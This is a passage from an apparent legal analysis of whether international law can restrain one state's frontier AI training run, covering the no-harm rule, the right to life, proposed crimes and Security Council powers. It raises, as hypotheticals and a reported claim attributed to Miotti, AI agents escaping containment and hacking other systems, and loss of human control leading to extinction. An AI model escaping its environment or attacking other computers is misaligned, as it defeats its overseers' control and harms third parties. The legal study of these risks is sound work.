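- **Authorisation (Article 6).** Nobody may carry out the activity without the government's permission. This also applies to activities already under way and to major changes in them. If the operator breaks the terms of its permission, the government must take appropriate action, which can include withdrawing it.
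- **Assessment (Article 7).** The government must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The operator can carry out the assessment, but an authority chosen by the government has to evaluate it, and the government is responsible for that authority's conclusions.
- **Notification (Article 8).** If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government must tell the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind it. It must then wait up to six months for their response before it decides whether to authorise the activity.
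- **Consultation (Article 9).** Any of the states concerned can ask for talks on preventive measures, and all of them must look for a solution that fairly balances their interests.

If the talks fail, the host state may go ahead. It must take the other states' interests into account, but the Commission said they have no veto, because these activities are lawful and usually important to the host's economy. The Commission also thought it unfair to let the activities proceed without consulting the people at risk, so it required the host state to consult the affected states.

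A host state that has already decided could hold consultations and ignore what it hears. The duty of good faith forbids this, and the tribunal in a 1957 dispute between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux said that consultations must not be "mere formalities". But bad faith is hard to prove. Article 14 also lets the host withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, and a government could put almost everything about a frontier model into one of those categories.

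The hearing would still be useful to State B. It would learn things about the run that satellite pictures could not show, and it could suggest safeguards and put its warnings on record. If State A never sends a notification, Article 11 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) lets State B ask for one, provided that it has reasonable grounds and explains them. If the two still disagree about the facts, either can ask for an impartial fact-finding commission under Article 19.

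### Whether the harm must be physical

The requirement of physical consequences is the most serious obstacle to using the 2001 articles for AI. The Commission included it to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies. The harm has to follow from the physical nature of the activity, without an intervening policy decision. In the commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, the articles cover the danger that the stockpile will explode, but not the danger that a government will use the weapons in a war, because that would require a decision.

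Some of the dangers people associate with AI are more like a war and others are more like an explosion. If State B fears that State A's government will use the finished model to attack it, a human decision comes between the training and the harm, and the articles do not apply. If it fears that the system will get out of its test environment and damage computers abroad without anyone intending this, the comparison with an accidental explosion is much better. (A data centre's own physical effects, such as emissions from the power plants that supply it, could fall under the articles too, but they are not what State B is complaining about.)

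Even the accident case is uncertain, because the damage would travel through computer networks. The signals in a cable are physical, but if that were enough to bring the damage under the articles, they would also cover much of the economic harm that the Commission wanted to exclude, since physical signals carry bank transfers too. State B would have a better argument if the accident could cause something like a power cut or an outbreak of disease.

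Defenders of the no-harm rule can reply that the Commission was limiting its own project, not the customary rule. The Commission said it wanted a manageable topic. In *Corfu Channel* the Court spoke of acts contrary to other states' rights and did not require a particular kind of consequence. This reply seems right, but without the articles State B loses their detailed procedure and has to rely on a more general duty of care. *Corfu Channel* offers little guidance on a lawful activity with a disputed risk, because it concerned a danger that Albania knew about.

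### Whether the rule covers more than the environment

Most of the cases are about air and water, and in 2025 the Court described the duty as one to prevent significant harm to the environment. So State A could argue that the rule does not apply to computer programs.

Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, rejects this kind of argument. The duty comes from an older principle that a state must not use its property to injure others, and *Corfu Channel* shows that the principle applies outside environmental law. The Commission's definition of harm also includes injury to people and property. In 2025, the Court took part of its explanation of due diligence from its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia, though the duty to prevent in that case came from a treaty.

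The *Alabama* arbitration, an older case that the International Law Commission discusses, resembles State A's position more closely than the pollution cases do. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy. The ship left Britain unarmed in 1862, took on guns elsewhere and attacked American merchant ships. When the United States claimed compensation, Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal disagreed and criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend its laws if they were too weak. It ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold.

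In both cases, a private company builds something in its own country, and the feared harm comes after the thing it built leaves. State A could not defend itself by saying it has no law on AI training. But the *Alabama* case concerned the special duties of neutral states in wartime, and Britain had agreed by treaty to the rules for the arbitration. The case shows how much due diligence can require once a duty exists, but it is weaker evidence that State A has such a duty in peacetime.

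A court would probably accept that the no-harm rule extends beyond the environment. But no international court has applied the rule to AI training, and one that did would not have to use the stringent standard of the climate opinion. The Court chose that standard because it considered the risk to the climate indisputably established, relying on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. No reports on AI have that authority. The UN's new scientific panel on AI might eventually produce such reports, but only if its experts agree.

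### Whether reasonable effort is enough

Under a duty of due diligence, State A could license the run, inspect it carefully and stay within the law even if a disaster followed. That is tolerable when the harm is a polluted river, which people can usually clean up, but less satisfactory if the harm is too large for anyone to repair or pay for.

The due diligence standard can be demanding in practice. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not shown due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. The Commission expects a much higher standard of care for ultra-hazardous activities, which rarely go wrong but can do grave damage when they do. It also thinks the host state should bear more of the burden of proving compliance than the complaining states.

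The Court accepted that a state may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures if it lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it. State A would find it hard to use this excuse. Its local company has about $3 billion worth of chips, and a government that can approve such a project and connect it to the grid can presumably find competent engineers to examine it or ask other countries for help.

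Still, the objection is partly right. The no-harm rule lets State B demand early on that State A be careful, but not that it eliminate the risk. Anyone who believes that a single failure would be catastrophic will want a guarantee, which would require a stricter rule.

### Solar geoengineering as a comparison

Lawyers are already arguing about whether the duty to prevent harm could amount to a ban on one new technology, solar geoengineering. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, for instance with particles sprayed from aircraft into the upper atmosphere. No country has deployed it. Possible side effects include disrupted monsoons and damage to the ozone layer, and temperatures would jump if a large programme suddenly stopped. Sulyok describes three ways to read the duty before any deployment or harm, and each would lead to a different result for State A.

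| Reading of the duty | For geoengineering | For State A's run |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No deployment unless the state can rule out harm to other countries | The run stops until the company shows that it cannot cause serious harm abroad |
| Safeguards | Deployment only under conditions such as caution, openness and prior assessment | The run continues under a licence, with testing and disclosure |
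| Side effects | Deployment is allowed, but the state must try to limit the damage and deal with what occurs | The run continues, and State A handles problems as they arise |

Sulyok thinks there are strong arguments for the ban. She rejects the side-effects reading because it would leave little of the duty to prevent. The climate opinion, issued two months after her article appeared, supports her on side effects because the Court confirmed that the duty arises before any harm. The opinion does not go as far as a ban, even for fossil fuels. Foster explains that the Court said a state might breach its duties by licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising production, but did not declare either unlawful in every case. The safeguards reading is therefore the closest to current law. On that reading, a careless decision to license State A's run could itself be a breach.

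AI training is a harder case than geoengineering, which is meant to change the atmosphere that all countries share and so would clearly have physical consequences abroad. State A's run is not meant to change anything outside the building. Other governments would also have less time to object to the run, because it will be over in 90 days. They could object to a geoengineering programme while it was growing, and some forms of geoengineering might have to continue for centuries.

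Sulyok notes that it is an open question whether research calls for less care than deployment. State A could say that an unreleased model is still research. That is a fair point about a small experiment, but a full-scale training run produces the complete model, which someone could copy. A small outdoor test of geoengineering, by contrast, releases few particles and leaves the full programme for later.

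So far, the duty to prevent harm has had little visible effect on geoengineering projects. The organisers of an outdoor experiment in Britain cancelled it over a conflict of interest, and Harvard dropped another after disagreements about how to oversee it. In 2024 Switzerland withdrew a UN proposal for further research after African countries objected. Domestic institutions and diplomats made these decisions without a ruling from an international court, though the law may have strengthened the opponents' arguments.

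### What State A would have to do

State A would first have to find out what the company is doing. It would have this duty even if no one had shown that the run is dangerous, because the Commission extended the duty of prevention to identifying which activities carry a risk. Competent officials would have to ask what the company is training, what the model might be able to do, whether it can reach outside networks, and how the company protects the weights from theft. They would also have to consider serious outside warnings.

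If a competent assessment found no real risk of significant harm abroad, State A could let the run continue without notifying anyone. It would have to reassess the risk if the facts changed, for example if the company's tests gave unexpected results.

If the assessment found such a risk, State A would have to require a licence, inform the states likely to be affected and consult them if they asked. It would also have to impose safeguards in proportion to the danger, which might include cutting the training cluster off from the internet, testing the model at fixed points during the run and making sure officials could shut it down. State A could then authorise the run over State B's objections.

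The procedure is slow compared with training. Article 8 allows six months for a response, twice the length of the run, so State A would have to start the procedure well before training began. If it discovered the risk on day 30, the run could be over before State B's answer was due. The Commission let the host state decide whether to stop an existing activity while considering a licence. If the possible harm were disastrous, though, State A would have trouble explaining why it had not paused the run.

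State A would be in the weakest position if it had plausible warnings and never investigated them. It could then be in breach even if the model turned out to be harmless. Its obligations to other states beyond making an assessment depend on whether training can harm them before the company releases the model. The no-harm rule does not settle that question, which depends on evidence.

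## The view that some domestic conduct concerns everyone

Under the no-harm rule, State B can object to State A's training run only because the danger might reach State B. But international law also prohibits some things that governments do entirely at home, such as torturing their own prisoners, even if no foreigner is hurt. On the third view, sufficiently reckless AI training might come to belong in the same class, and State B could then object without showing that anything had crossed a border.

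No treaty or international court puts training in that class today. A more modest argument is that the human right to life already obliges every state to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. This argument requires much less new law, so it is the more useful version of this view for State B.

### How a state's treatment of its own people became an international matter

Until 1945 international law mostly left governments free to treat their own citizens as they liked, apart from treaties on particular subjects such as slavery and minorities. Human rights treaties changed this. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 has more than 170 parties, and each has promised the others to respect the rights of people in its own territory, which makes conditions in a local prison an international matter. Joining is voluntary, but a state may not be able to leave. When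 North Korea tried to withdraw in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the Covenant, concluded that withdrawal was impossible. Some of the rights, such as the right not to be killed arbitrarily, also bind states outside the Covenant under customary international law.

The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as killing, or certain other acts, with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The crime can take place in peacetime and inside one country. In 1951 the International Court of Justice said that the Convention's principles bind states whether or not they have consented to a treaty. Parties to the Convention must also try to prevent genocide. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia, the Court held that this duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but that a state breaches it only if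 genocide occurs. That requirement would be a poor model for regulating a dangerous experiment. Under the no-harm rule, by contrast, carelessness can be a breach even if no harm results.

The ban on genocide is also a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), so a treaty between two governments to help each other commit genocide would be void. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a rule becomes peremptory when the international community of states as a whole accepts that it allows no exceptions. In 2022 the International Law Commission took this to mean a very large and representative majority of states, so one host state could not block such a rule by refusing consent. The Commission gave a list of examples, which it said was incomplete. The list includes the bans on aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture, as well as the basic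 rules of humanitarian law and the right of self-determination. Nothing on it resembles a ban on a technology.

An obligation owed to all (*erga omnes*) is a duty to the whole community of states, so any of them may invoke a breach. The International Court of Justice introduced the idea in 1970 in the *Barcelona Traction* case, a dispute about a Canadian company's electricity business in Spain. It contrasted a state's duties towards particular foreign investors with the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. Because the concept determines who may complain but does not create the duty, State B would first have to find a treaty or custom that limits State A's run. Whether a court could hear the complaint is a separate question. In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court added the duty to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases, because all states share an interest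 in the atmosphere. An obligation can therefore be owed to all even if it covers ordinary activities, such as operating a power station, that are not morally comparable to genocide.

Universal jurisdiction concerns individuals. CADE's *Jurisdiction*, a guide for people who work on internet policy, defines it as a state's power to punish certain crimes, such as piracy, war crimes and genocide, wherever they happened and whoever committed them. In 2022 a court in Koblenz, Germany, sentenced a former Syrian colonel, Anwar Raslan, to life in prison for crimes against humanity at a detention centre in Damascus. Germany did not need Syria's consent to try him, but it could do so only because he had moved to Germany, since German police could not have arrested him in Damascus.

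The responsibility to protect is a political commitment that UN members made at a summit in 2005. Each state accepted a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Members also said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council if a government manifestly failed to do so. The commitment gives individual states no new right to intervene. The Council can act without the host state's consent under its existing Charter powers.

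Governments have resisted attempts to extend the list. In May 2008 Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar, and the military government held up foreign aid. The French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested delivering the aid anyway under the responsibility to protect. Other governments objected that a natural disaster was not one of the four crimes. In 2009 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, warned that extending the commitment to disasters, climate change or HIV/AIDS would undermine the agreement behind it. Governments would probably raise the same objections if State B invoked the responsibility to protect over a training run.

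### Whether training can meet the moral test

Apart from the climate duty, these rules mostly cover grave wrongs against identifiable people, which nearly every government condemns, including governments that commit them. A state accused of torture, for example, usually denies the accusation and hardly ever claims a right to torture. An individual state's consent also matters less for these rules than for most, because no government has a respectable reason to want an exemption.

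A training run does not harm anyone merely by taking place, but its critics say that it exposes people to risk, which can be a serious wrong in itself. Most countries punish drunk driving even when the driver gets home safely. International law occasionally works this way too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing and stockpiling such weapons, so a member that does either breaks it before anyone falls ill. But that ban binds states through a treaty, and it covers only germs and toxins held in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, while the company in State A can list many peaceful uses for its model.

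Condemnation of reckless AI development has grown in the past few years. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that AI could become an existential risk to humanity. He asked for binding rules and independent oversight (Kumari, *UN rights chief warns unchecked AI can pose 'existential risk' to humanity*) and wanted states to agree on limits that no developer may cross (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month several world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but said the situation needed practical solutions.

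These statements show concern, but they are poor evidence that a prohibition already exists. Türk was asking governments to make rules. "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" he said, according to New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026). National bans would be better evidence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, who runs a group that campaigns for such bans, describes a British bill to prohibit superintelligence, which Alex Sobel MP introduced on 8 September 2026, and similar legislation that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced in the United States. Even if both countries passed these bans, a peremptory norm would need acceptance from a very large majority of states.

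Governments have not agreed to ban even autonomous weapons, whose purpose is to kill, so they are unlikely to agree soon that training a general-purpose model is a grave wrong. In July 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called machines that choose and kill people without human control "morally repugnant" and said that international law must ban them. Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots* reports that scores of countries support a treaty, but that the United States, Russia and Israel have resisted negotiating a binding ban.

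Human cloning is a closer comparison than torture because, like AI development, it takes place in a laboratory inside one country, and its effects need never cross a border. In 1997 UNESCO's members declared that states should not permit the reproductive cloning of human beings, and hardly any government disagreed. But when the UN tried to write a binding treaty, states divided over whether to ban cloning for medical research as well, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Separating forbidden activity from useful research is even harder for AI, because developers use the same chips and much the same methods for models that everyone accepts as for those a ban would target.

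### Using a model and training one

Governments can use AI to do things that international law already prohibits. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* (2026) describes a scenario in which an intelligence officer oversees the development of a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer knows that others could misuse the system, and the government later uses it to round up and detain members of one group. The detentions are an international matter because international law prohibits them, whether officials use AI or a paper list.

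It is harder to say whether the officer is guilty of anything, because the wrong came after the model was built. Someone who supplies the means for a crime can be guilty if they knew what the means were for. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the pesticide Zyklon B to Auschwitz, because he knew that the SS was using it to kill people. Making pesticide remained legal. By this reasoning, if State A's officials had commissioned the model to find and detain a minority, the training could be part of the crime. Training a general model that a later government might abuse is different, because somebody else has to decide to abuse it.

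Existing AI law mostly follows the same division. Article 16 of the Council of Europe's AI convention requires members to consider whether they need a moratorium or ban on certain *uses* of AI that are incompatible with human rights. It does not prohibit large training runs as such.

The division works less well for accidents during training, because there is no later user to blame. This is the case that worries people who think AI might cause human extinction, and the right to life becomes important here.

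### The argument from the right to life

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, make the fullest argument that states already have a duty here. Their argument has six steps.

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction, and although nobody knows the probability, it is above zero. People could lose control of a system more capable than they are, and its goals could turn out to conflict with theirs. If both happened, there might be no second chance.
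2. Precaution, familiar from environmental law, is a general principle of international law. It grew out of concern for human health as well as nature, and it already appears in rules on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety.
3. The right to life binds every state. It is in the 1966 Covenant and the regional human rights treaties, and states recognise it so widely that it is also custom.
4. States must protect people's lives as well as refrain from killing them. The threat need not come from a government or even from a person. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to mudslides in Russia, so it should cover a private company's model and a system that nobody controls.
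5. The duty extends to people in other countries if activities on a state's territory threaten their lives.
6. The duty covers grave threats that remain uncertain. In its guidance on the right to life, General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee included "reasonably foreseeable threats" and said that a state can be in breach even if nobody dies. It also endorsed precaution for environmental dangers.

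Druzin and colleagues conclude that every state must regulate AI development to reduce the risk of extinction. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, so the duty falls on their governments. A government would have to assess the danger, pass laws, and control the licensing, operation, security and supervision of AI development. If an AI disaster short of extinction killed people, the government would have to investigate and prosecute those responsible. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of the regulation to others and do not claim that the right to life bans training or sets a limit in FLOP.

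This argument avoids one of State B's worst problems under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which cover only harm caused through physical consequences. The right to life has no such condition, so it applies whether a death is caused by a flood, a virus or commands sent over a network.

The second and third steps are weaker than they look. On precaution, Druzin and colleagues themselves cite contrary authorities. In a 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops, a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks it applies only to the environment. The International Court of Justice has since treated precaution as part of due diligence, but it was answering a question about the climate. Under customary law, a state that has joined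 no human rights treaty is certainly bound not to kill people arbitrarily. It is less clear that the state must also follow a precautionary reading developed by expert committees and regional courts, because other states have not necessarily accepted those bodies' interpretations as law.

### People abroad

Human rights treaties mostly protect people within a state's jurisdiction, which here means people over whom the state has some power or control. Does a company's activity inside State A bring everyone it might endanger under State A's jurisdiction?

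Druzin and colleagues argue that some domestic conduct concerns everyone. They rely partly on a 2017 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities under their authority or effective control. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child took a similar position in 2021 on a complaint by Greta Thunberg and fifteen other young people about the greenhouse gas emissions of five countries. It accepted that a state could owe duties to children abroad whom its emissions foreseeably harmed, but dismissed the complaint because the young people had not gone to the national courts first.

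The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view in April 2024, in a climate change case that six young people in Portugal had brought against Portugal and 32 other states. It held that the other states did not have jurisdiction over people in Portugal merely because those states' emissions affected them. The Court was concerned that ruling otherwise would give states duties to people almost anywhere in the world. The same concern applies to AI, since a single model might endanger everyone.

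The American and Chinese governments can also resist this step. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people who are both in its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it.

For extinction, the argument does not need to cover people abroad. A run that could kill everyone could kill the inhabitants of State A, who are within its jurisdiction on any view, so State A would have the duty even if it owed nothing to anyone in State B. Other states could take an interest in the run, just as they can in State A's prisons, because the parties to a human rights treaty make their promises to one another. This is a true case of domestic conduct that concerns everyone. The argument does not help State B with a lesser danger, such as a cyberattack that would shut down hospitals in State B and leave State A unharmed.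 For that, State B would need either the disputed fifth step or the no-harm rule.

### A real and foreseeable risk

The traditional test is strict. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and his father, killing the father. The European Court of Human Rights held that the police would have breached the right to life only if they knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to an identified person, and it found no breach. No expert could say that State A's run posed an immediate risk to anyone in particular.

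Druzin and colleagues correctly reply that *Osman* was about protecting individuals from criminals, and that courts use a broader test for dangerous activities. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people in the houses below, and the Court found Turkey in breach although nobody could have predicted the day or the victims. But methane was a well-understood danger, and experts had warned the authorities about it two years earlier. The Court's other cases in this line, such as one about a Russian reservoir that flooded homes near Vladivostok, also involved familiar hazards.

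Claimants have had less success in cases about uncertain or distant dangers. The Human Rights Committee considered a case about rising seas that might make islands in the Torres Strait uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. It found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to home and family life and to their culture, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect them. Druzin and colleagues cite this decision to show that a threat need not be imminent. In 1997 the European Court rejected a claim by people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown a serious, specific and imminent danger. That case was about their right to a court hearing, but its facts, which involved an unlikely disaster at a single industrial site, are very close to State A's situation.

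A January 2025 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights is more helpful to State B. The court found that Italy had breached the right to life by failing to respond properly to criminals' decades of dumping and burning toxic waste near Naples. It took a precautionary approach and said that Italy could not rely on scientific uncertainty about how the pollution had affected each person. However, everyone in that case agreed that the waste was dangerous, whereas experts disagree about whether the danger from AI exists.

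The answer also depends on which danger State B alleges. Miotti recalls that in the summer of 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked another company. After that, a government could hardly claim that it could not foresee a system escaping its test environment and damaging computers elsewhere. Extinction requires several further steps that nobody has seen happen.

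### From a non-zero risk to a duty

Druzin and colleagues argue from a probability of extinction that experts generally accept is above zero, without claiming that extinction is likely. They cite a survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They think the possible loss is large enough to outweigh the uncertainty.

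"Above zero" covers too wide a range to support a duty by itself. With eight billion people alive, a one in ten chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, while a one in a trillion chance means 0.008. These risks would justify very different laws, and the second might justify none. Almost any new technology carries some conceivable chance of catastrophe, so a duty that applied to any chance above zero would cover far more than AI.

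In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a German woman's demand that her government act against experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which she feared would create black holes and destroy the Earth. The court said that she had to explain coherently how the experiments could cause this damage, however large it might be, and that general distrust of established physics was not enough. AI warnings would do much better under this test, because many leading researchers take them seriously and can describe how the harm might happen. The test is still useful because it requires a plausible mechanism and credible evidence instead of a bare possibility.

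Critics also object that precaution could mean losing some of AI's benefits. Druzin and colleagues quote John McGinnis, an American law professor, who argues that these benefits are certain, that experts disagree about extinction, and that regulation should wait until governments know more. They answer that precaution, as usually formulated, requires cost-effective measures, which means choosing the least expensive way to reach a given level of safety, not weighing AI's benefits against the risk. They also point out that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

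Their reply justifies some regulation, but it does not establish how much safety a government should require. An inspection of the cluster and a shutdown plan would cost the company very little. Stopping a run on $3 billion worth of chips would be expensive, and under this argument State A could reasonably ask for better evidence first. Human rights courts also give governments considerable discretion over how to protect life.

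Druzin and colleagues consider a stronger reading of precaution, under which a developer must prove that its product is safe. They admit that this reading has too little international support, and they apply it to putting AI products on the market, which State A's company has not yet done. They also consider a weaker reading, under which precaution permits regulation but does not require it, so State A would be free to do nothing. The weaker reading could still help State B defend its own restrictions on chips or models, since trade tribunals have accepted that a government may act in good faith on a respected minority of scientific opinion.

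The argument therefore supports a duty to investigate a credible threat of mass death and to have some legal means of controlling it. It supports stronger measures only if evidence about a particular run justifies them.

### Common concern and common heritage

States sometimes call a problem a "common concern of humankind" when they agree that it affects everyone but do not want to give up control over it. In 1988 Malta proposed that the UN declare the climate part of the common *heritage* of mankind. The General Assembly preferred "common concern", and the phrase appeared in the preambles of the 1992 climate and biodiversity treaties. The biodiversity treaty is more relevant to data centres, because most of the species it protects live inside particular countries. Its members accept that conserving them is a common concern, and also reaffirm each state's sovereign right to exploit its own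 resources.

If states described advanced AI in this way, State A could no longer claim that its run was nobody else's business. Other governments could ask for information and would have a better case for negotiating rules. But the phrase alone would not oblige State A to stop, and lawyers disagree about whether it creates any duties. Governments came close to this description in 2023 in the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature".

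*The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence* (Castel and Castel, 2016) proposed a much bigger change, in which superintelligence would be the common heritage of mankind. No state or company could appropriate it, and an international authority would license everyone who worked on it. The model is the deep seabed, which states govern jointly under the law of the sea. But the seabed was outside every country's territory when states made that arrangement, whereas State A already has the building, the chips and the company, and would have to agree to hand over control.

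### Making superintelligence a crime

A more drastic suggestion is to make building superintelligence a crime against humanity. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, these crimes include acts like murder, extermination and enslavement, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians by someone who knows about the attack. Training a model is not an attack on anyone. The prosecutor must also ordinarily prove that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. A developer who goes ahead despite believing there is a 10% chance of disaster is reckless, which does not meet that standard.

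The law of genocide has the same gap, because a company that killed everyone by accident would not have intended to destroy any particular group. Castel and Castel add that proving intent might be impossible if machines committed genocide on their own.

States would therefore have to create a new crime. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, as a crime separate from genocide and crimes against humanity. It would cover someone who released a virus to kill everybody, but not the developer most people worry about, who hopes the model will be safe. The crime of ecocide that Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed to the International Criminal Court's members in 2024 would be easier to adapt. It applies to unlawful or wanton acts by people who know that severe environmental damage is substantially likely. A similar crime for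 AI could punish recklessness, although prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer knew disaster was substantially likely.

Pearce (2025), in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, thinks the Court is worth studying as a model because an AI treaty would have to control companies and researchers as well as governments. He is especially interested in its rules on cooperation between states and its practice of leaving cases to national courts that are willing and able to handle them. But he concedes that people may reasonably find the crimes the Court now tries far more heinous than exceeding a limit on AI development. He also concedes that the Court tries individuals and not corporations, and that states are unlikely to give an international criminal court power over AI.

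Consent would also remain a problem. If the Court's members added a new crime, the amendment would bind only the members that accepted it, and the United States and China have not joined the Court. Other countries could try State A's engineers under universal jurisdiction only after the crime was widely accepted in customary law, and only if the engineers travelled abroad or State A handed them over.

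### State A's duties to its own people

State A's training run breaks no peremptory norm and involves none of the four crimes covered by the responsibility to protect. Foreign prosecutors have no basis for charging the company's engineers. The size of the run alone would not change these conclusions, but they would change if State A were training the model for an atrocity, for example to identify members of a minority for detention.

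If State A has joined the 1966 Covenant, as most countries have, it owes its own people protection from reasonably foreseeable threats to their lives. The precautions would be much the same as under the no-harm rule, from investigating credible warnings to pausing the run if officials found a serious danger. But State A would have to take them even if no other country had complained and the danger stayed within its territory.

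A government that took these steps in good faith could probably let the run finish, even if State B's experts would have stopped it. If State A refused to investigate at all, State B could accuse it of neglecting the right to life and raise the matter at the Human Rights Council. The Council can criticise State A and appoint people to investigate, but it cannot order the company to switch off the cluster. The Security Council can impose binding measures without first finding that anyone has committed a crime.

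## The view that the Security Council can bind the host state

The UN Security Council could order State A to stop its run even if State A has broken no rule. The Council would only have to decide that the run threatens international peace, and State A accepted its power to decide this when it joined the United Nations. Legally, this is the least disputed way to limit a host state that has signed no AI treaty. The votes would be hard to get, because any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a binding measure, and two of them host about four-fifths of the world's AI compute.

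### From a threat to a binding order

Four articles in Chapter VII of the UN Charter set out what the Council can do.

- **Article 39.** The Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
- **Article 40.** It can call for provisional measures to keep the situation from getting worse, without prejudging anyone's rights. A pause in training would fit here.
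- **Article 41.** It can order measures short of force. The article mentions cutting off trade and communications, but those are only examples. The Council could forbid all UN members to sell State A chips, or order State A itself to shut down the cluster.
- **Article 42.** It can authorise force if it thinks that milder measures would be inadequate. (When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 without such authority, the Council condemned the strike in Resolution 487.)

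Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. State A could not rely on Article 2(7), which does not cover enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty. The International Court of Justice considered this rule in 1992, after the Council ordered Libya to comply with American and British requests to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland. Libya argued that an aviation treaty let it try them at home, but the court held provisionally that the Council's order prevailed. So even if State A had promised foreign investors in another treaty to leave the data centre alone, it would still have to obey a Council order to shut it down.

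The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In the *Tadić* case of 1995, the appeals judges of the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called it more of a political concept than a legal one, but said the Council must stay within the UN's purposes and principles. In practice, the Council can treat almost any situation as a threat if nine members vote to do so and no permanent member votes against.

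Supporters of the host-state view can accept all of this and reply that the Council's authority still rests on consent, because State A agreed to be bound by later decisions when it joined the UN. They are formally right, and this is why Chapter VII does not contradict *Lotus* or *Nicaragua*. But the consent is weak. State A agreed to a procedure without knowing what the Council would use it for, and the Charter has no withdrawal clause. Indonesia announced its withdrawal in 1965 and returned the next year. A state that consented decades ago also can no longer use its consent to bargain.

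### How far the Council has reached into domestic affairs

Southern Rhodesia was a British colony whose white minority government declared independence in 1965 to avoid majority rule. The Council found a threat to the peace, and in December 1966 it imposed its first mandatory sanctions, which banned trade in goods such as tobacco, chrome and oil. Dean Acheson, a former American secretary of state, complained that Rhodesia's form of government was its own affair. Britain was still the lawful sovereign and had asked for the sanctions, which weakens the case as a precedent.

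South Africa had a recognised government that did not consent. In Resolution 418 of November 1977, the Council imposed an arms embargo and found that South Africa's *acquisition* of arms threatened the peace. The resolution helps State B because it shows that the Charter can supply the accepted rule that *Nicaragua* requires. The Council could make the same finding about State A's acquisition of chips. However, South Africa was also attacking its neighbours, and other governments suspected it of developing nuclear weapons.

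Soldiers overthrew Haiti's elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991. The Council imposed an oil and arms embargo in 1993, and in July 1994 it authorised a multinational force to remove the military leaders. They agreed to leave while American troops were on their way. The Council had authorised force to settle who should govern a country, but Aristide, whom other states still recognised as president, had asked for action, and the Council called the situation unique.

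The Ebola outbreak of 2014 is the closest case to an AI accident because it involved no attack. In Resolution 2177, which 134 states sponsored, the Security Council called the extent of the outbreak a threat to international peace and security. But the resolution did not invoke Chapter VII, and it mostly urged other countries to keep their borders open and send help, which Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wanted.

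So the Council can treat a racist government, a coup or a virus as a threat. But in these four cases it never overrode a recognised, unwilling government at peace with its neighbours. An order to stop State A's run would do that, and State A's diplomats would certainly object on that ground.

### A general rule for every state

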